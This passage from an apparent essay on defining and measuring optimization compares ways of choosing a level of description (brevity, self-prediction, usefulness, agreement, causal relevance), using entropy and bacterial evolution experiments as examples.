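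The best reply is that a relation between a system and a frame is still a fact about the system. Carlo Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, gives the example of entropy, which depends on how many detailed states a description treats as one. Air has one entropy function if it pushes on a single piston and another if it pushes on two pistons, one behind a filter that lets only oxygen through and the other behind a filter that lets only nitrogen through. Each function correctly describes a different physical interaction, and a cup of tea cools regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules.

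The measure seems more subjective, because it often consists of probabilities. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried that a better-informed observer would be less surprised by an outcome and so would see less optimization. Another replied that a controlled experiment can replace beliefs. For example, an experimenter could prepare an untidy room twice and put a tidying robot in it only once. If such rooms become tidy without a robot once in 2,048 trials, the robot scores 11 bits, however confident anyone was that it would work. For bacteria, the experimenter can approximate the control by starting each new culture from a single cell chosen at random, which gives fitter cells little advantage.

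Kagan and colleagues would instead classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change with their own past activity. They consider Class III necessary for agency. But this classification also depends on the choice of frame. A neural network in training belongs to Class III if its weights count as part of the rule. If the weights count as part of the state, it belongs to Class II, because the rule for updating them is fixed.

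The objection still has some force if observers can choose any frame. Rovelli imagines a box of moving balls. If we paint yellow the balls that start in the right half, they spread out, and an entropy based on their average position rises. If we instead paint red the balls that end in the left half, they gather there, and the corresponding entropy falls. The balls move identically in both cases. Rovelli conjectures that almost any motion in a complex enough system has rising entropy under some description. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame.

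### Is an ordering enough?

One way to reduce the problem is to use a definition that requires fewer choices. Under an ordering-only definition, such as Dovetail's, a system optimizes if its state moves up a given ranking. Switching between minutes per doubling and doublings per hour changed the size of a target from 4.2 bits to 1.4, but bacteria that double every 25 minutes rank above those that double every 50 on either scale.

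But *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* shows that other choices remain. An observer must decide when to check a state's rank, or how to combine the ranks of states at different times, and ranks cannot be averaged. Requiring every step to be an improvement would exclude systems that get worse before they get better. A ranking of outcomes is also not enough to compare some gambles, such as equal chances of the best and third-best outcomes against the certainty of the second-best.

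We could turn ranks into numbers by asking how often a default process would do at least as well. *Optimisation Measures* gives a case where this method gives the higher score to the action with the lower average value. Suppose three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. One action always produces 3, while another produces 4 half the time and 0 half the time. The first has an average value of 3 and the second an average of 2, but the first scores 0.58 bits and the second scores 0.79 on average, because the ranking doesn't include how much worse 0 is than 3.

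Alex Altair, who studies the theory of agents, replies that agents need such information to choose between gambles, but that a ranking is enough to define optimization. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but not of comparisons between systems. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another companion page to Dovetail's overview, acknowledges that comparing the strength of two optimizing systems typically requires a probability measure or a utility function. The definition also depends on the choice of ranking, which the observer supplies as an input in Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization*.

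### Targets that are short to state

In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair proposes handling contrived orderings by giving simpler explanations more weight, with simplicity measured by Kolmogorov complexity. He illustrates the problem with coins. Suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row about once in a million tries, so after 20 heads the two-headed coin is about a thousand times as likely as a fair one. Any particular jumbled sequence is just as improbable from a fair coin, but we do not conclude that someone rigged the coin to produce it, because there are about a million such sequences and each possible rigging has a tiny prior probability.

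For attractors, this suggests comparing the bits needed to state a target with the bits saved by using it to describe what happens. The billiard-table target that covers 99 per cent of a million arrangements saves only 0.014 bits per run, but stating which arrangements it leaves out takes about 81,000 bits.

The description of the *E. coli* that evolved in the heat is much better founded. Choosing *rpoB*, *rpoC* and *rho* from a list of 4,000 genes takes about 33 bits. Each of the 114 populations had a mutation in at least one of these genes, a 5.5-bit target, which saves more than 600 bits in total. By contrast, listing all 11 mutations in one population takes over 200 bits and helps little in describing another.

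The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Without a list of genes, we would have to give the positions of each gene's first and last letters in the genome, which takes about 130 bits for all three genes. The target still saves far more bits than that. But with only seven populations it would save about 38 bits, so it would pass with the list and fail without it. Switching between two programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Altair acknowledges this dependence on the language. The difference matters little when there is a lot of data, but it can easily exceed the 1.5 bits that separate the two measures of five ones.

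In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair suggests a different test, that a system is objectively being optimized if its *state* becomes simpler. Ice, for example, has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than liquid water. This test does not work for selection in general. A genome with 1,000 sites might start as all zeros and be under selection for exactly 500 ones. The starting state is easy to describe, but a typical final state takes about 995 bits to describe, even though the target is still simple to describe.

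Altair also argues that real targets should be simple because an optimizer has to store its target in only part of the system. That does not apply to natural selection, which has no stored target, but there may be another reason to expect simple results. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue that under certain circumstances the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely to be simple, and that different problems will share such solutions more often than a purely random model predicts. A simple phenotype that evolves in two environments may therefore be weaker evidence of a common target than it seems.

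### Levels that predict their own future

Another approach is to prefer levels of description whose variables predict their own future as well as the full detail would. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas and colleagues compare such levels to software. When a program sets c to a + b, the result depends on a and b but not on individual electrons in the chip. They prove that any level with this predictive property is also causally self-contained, so anyone who wants to change its future can work with the level's own variables and ignore finer detail. This result holds only if the full description is complete, which is a serious limitation for wild populations.

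Mean fitness alone fails this test. It rose from 1.05 in the earlier example, where half the population had a fitness of 1.0 and half 1.1, but it would stay at 1.05 if everyone had that fitness. An observer needs at least the variance too. Even so, mean fitness can be a fairly good guide in a particular setting. The curve without a ceiling from the long-term *E. coli* experiment implies that fitness w rises at a rate of

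dw/dt ≈ 0.00049 w^(−9.5),

which depends only on w. It describes the average of the populations better than it describes each one, since those with high mutation rates improved faster. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, argues that the independence of higher levels comes in degrees, and this case supports treating self-prediction that way.

A description can be useless even when finer detail would not improve its forecasts. For example, one that puts every state into a single group always predicts correctly that nothing will change, and no finer detail helps to forecast pure noise. Rosas and colleagues group histories that lead to the same forecast. Noise and constants each need only one group, so they count as trivial. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, cites a proof that the best grouping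 is unique, apart from cases with zero probability. The data therefore determine the groups, but only after an observer has chosen what to predict.

*Emergence* (2025) also raises the question of how self-contained levels relate to novelty. This question matters in practice for evolution, because a list of ecological functions might be enough to predict its own future for a million years and then fail when a lineage evolves the ability to digest a new food.

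### Usefulness and agreement

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks whether a description allows a shorter account of the data. Geometry Matters explains that, by this criterion, a pattern is real if some description is more efficient than listing every element, whether or not anyone can find that description. Dennett's illustration, reprinted by Bedau and Humphreys, is a set of 900-dot pictures of regular squares with different amounts of noise. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, specifying the errors takes about 73 bits, and describing the squares adds only a little. At 25 per cent, the errors take about 730 bits. At 50 per cent, the picture is random and can only be described by listing all 900 dots.

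This is close to Altair's criterion, but Dennett does not look for a single best description. A culture can contain real patterns in its genes, metabolism and growth at once. McAllister points out that data exhibit many patterns and asks how we can tell which are evidence of a phenomenon. If we choose by usefulness, the answer depends on our purpose. A doctor choosing an antibiotic may need to know which resistance genes have mutated, while someone predicting how acidic a culture will become may need only the share of fermenters.

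When observers with different purposes agree on a description, their agreement needs explaining. *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* compares such agreement to the repeated evolution of a crab-like body in separate lineages. People differ in what they model as agents, and when, but they nearly all treat humans as agents and rocks as non-agents. Something about humans and rocks presumably causes this agreement. A reader commenting on the essay adds that disagreement doesn't prove a description is purely subjective, since people once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid.

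Agreement between descriptions is good evidence only if the descriptions are independent, just as the similarity between crabs is surprising only if they did not inherit their shape from a common ancestor. Mutations in different *E. coli* populations overlapped more than expected by chance, whether they were grouped by gene or by operon, but operons consist of genes, so we would expect the two groupings to agree. The anoles provide better evidence, because a method that did not use the ecomorph categories also found convergence.

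### Distinctions that affect the system

The last test concerns which differences change what happens inside the system. In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, Flack (2017) proposes that the parts of many adaptive systems respond to regularities in their surroundings rather than to every detail. *New paper answers causation conundrum* (2017) describes how this happens in neural and social systems, where the resulting patterns in turn affect how the parts behave.

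For example, birds find peppered moths by colour, so two genotypes that produce the same colour and are otherwise alike have the same chance of being eaten. In the glucose cultures, respirators grow on acetate regardless of which species of fermenter released it. The exact DNA sequence can affect mutation even when it does not affect selection, as the silent changes near the hotspot in *P. fluorescens* showed. But the cells in a flask respond to sugar and waste. Mean fitness summarizes the results, and nothing in the flask responds to it directly.

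This test takes some of the choice away from the observer. Rovelli uses a version of it for entropy, in which the relevant variables are those through which one system affects another. But several descriptions may still pass the test. Rovelli adds small balls to the box, each attracted only to its own set of large balls, and entropy rises relative to some of the small balls and falls relative to others. Likewise, a bird and a parasite may respond to different features of the same moth.

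### Genotype, phenotype, function and fitness compared

The table applies the five tests to the main results so far.

| Test | Genotype | Phenotype | Ecological function | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short to state | A few named genes pass, but a whole sequence fails | One trait passes, but a long list costs more | Passes for two roles on glucose | Passes, since a threshold is one number |
| Predicts its own future | Passes if the state includes the whole population and its surroundings, but leaves out little | Can fail, since identical organisms may have different mutations available | Passes in a model where strains differ little in vigour | The mean alone fails, though it can be a rough guide |
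| Useful for prediction | Good for resistance to some drugs | Good for which moths birds will eat | Good for the ratio of fermenters to respirators | Good for which of two types will spread, if conditions stay the same |
| Independent descriptions agree | Weak evidence, since groupings of mutations overlap | Two methods found convergence in anoles, but its extent depends on the number of body types | Growth and waste fit together on glucose, but genes did not reliably predict who ate cellobiose | Two measures show the same long-term rise, but rank populations differently |
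| Affects the system | Exact letters affect mutation | Traits such as colour affect selection | Waste products affect neighbours | Nothing responds to the mean itself |

Several of the tests count against treating one complete genome as evolution's target, because its description is long, it seldom recurs, and many of its letters may make no difference to selection. Self-prediction is a reason to record full genotypes, but not to treat any one of them as the target. Targets defined by particular traits or roles do better on the tests, especially when an experiment shows why the finer details do not matter. The tests also count against the billiard table's announced list of arrangements, which is long, predicts nothing, and has no effect on how the balls move.

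These criteria conflict mainly over fitness, which is short to state and often useful, but does not determine its own future and has no effect as a separate quantity. A full genotype has nearly the opposite strengths. For an attractor definition, self-prediction should probably count most, at least in the weak sense that the recorded state determines whether a population will reach the target. If two populations share a recorded state but only one recovers, that state is neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the basin. Brevity and usefulness are good reasons to choose among the descriptions that pass this test. An observer can also keep mean fitness as the target while recording the shares of all the types as the state.

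Self-prediction is also the test with the least evidence from nature. To apply it to phenotypes, biologists would need to disturb populations with matching traits and different genotypes, then follow their recovery for many generations. Kempher and colleagues' experiment with three bacterial founders partly meets these requirements, but the founders differed in growth rate from the start. For ecological functions, nobody knows how often a role would evolve again after every organism that could perform it had disappeared. Evidence for the measure is also incomplete, because the obvious control for selection is the same lineage evolving without it, and no one has such a control for the anoles or the Andean birds.
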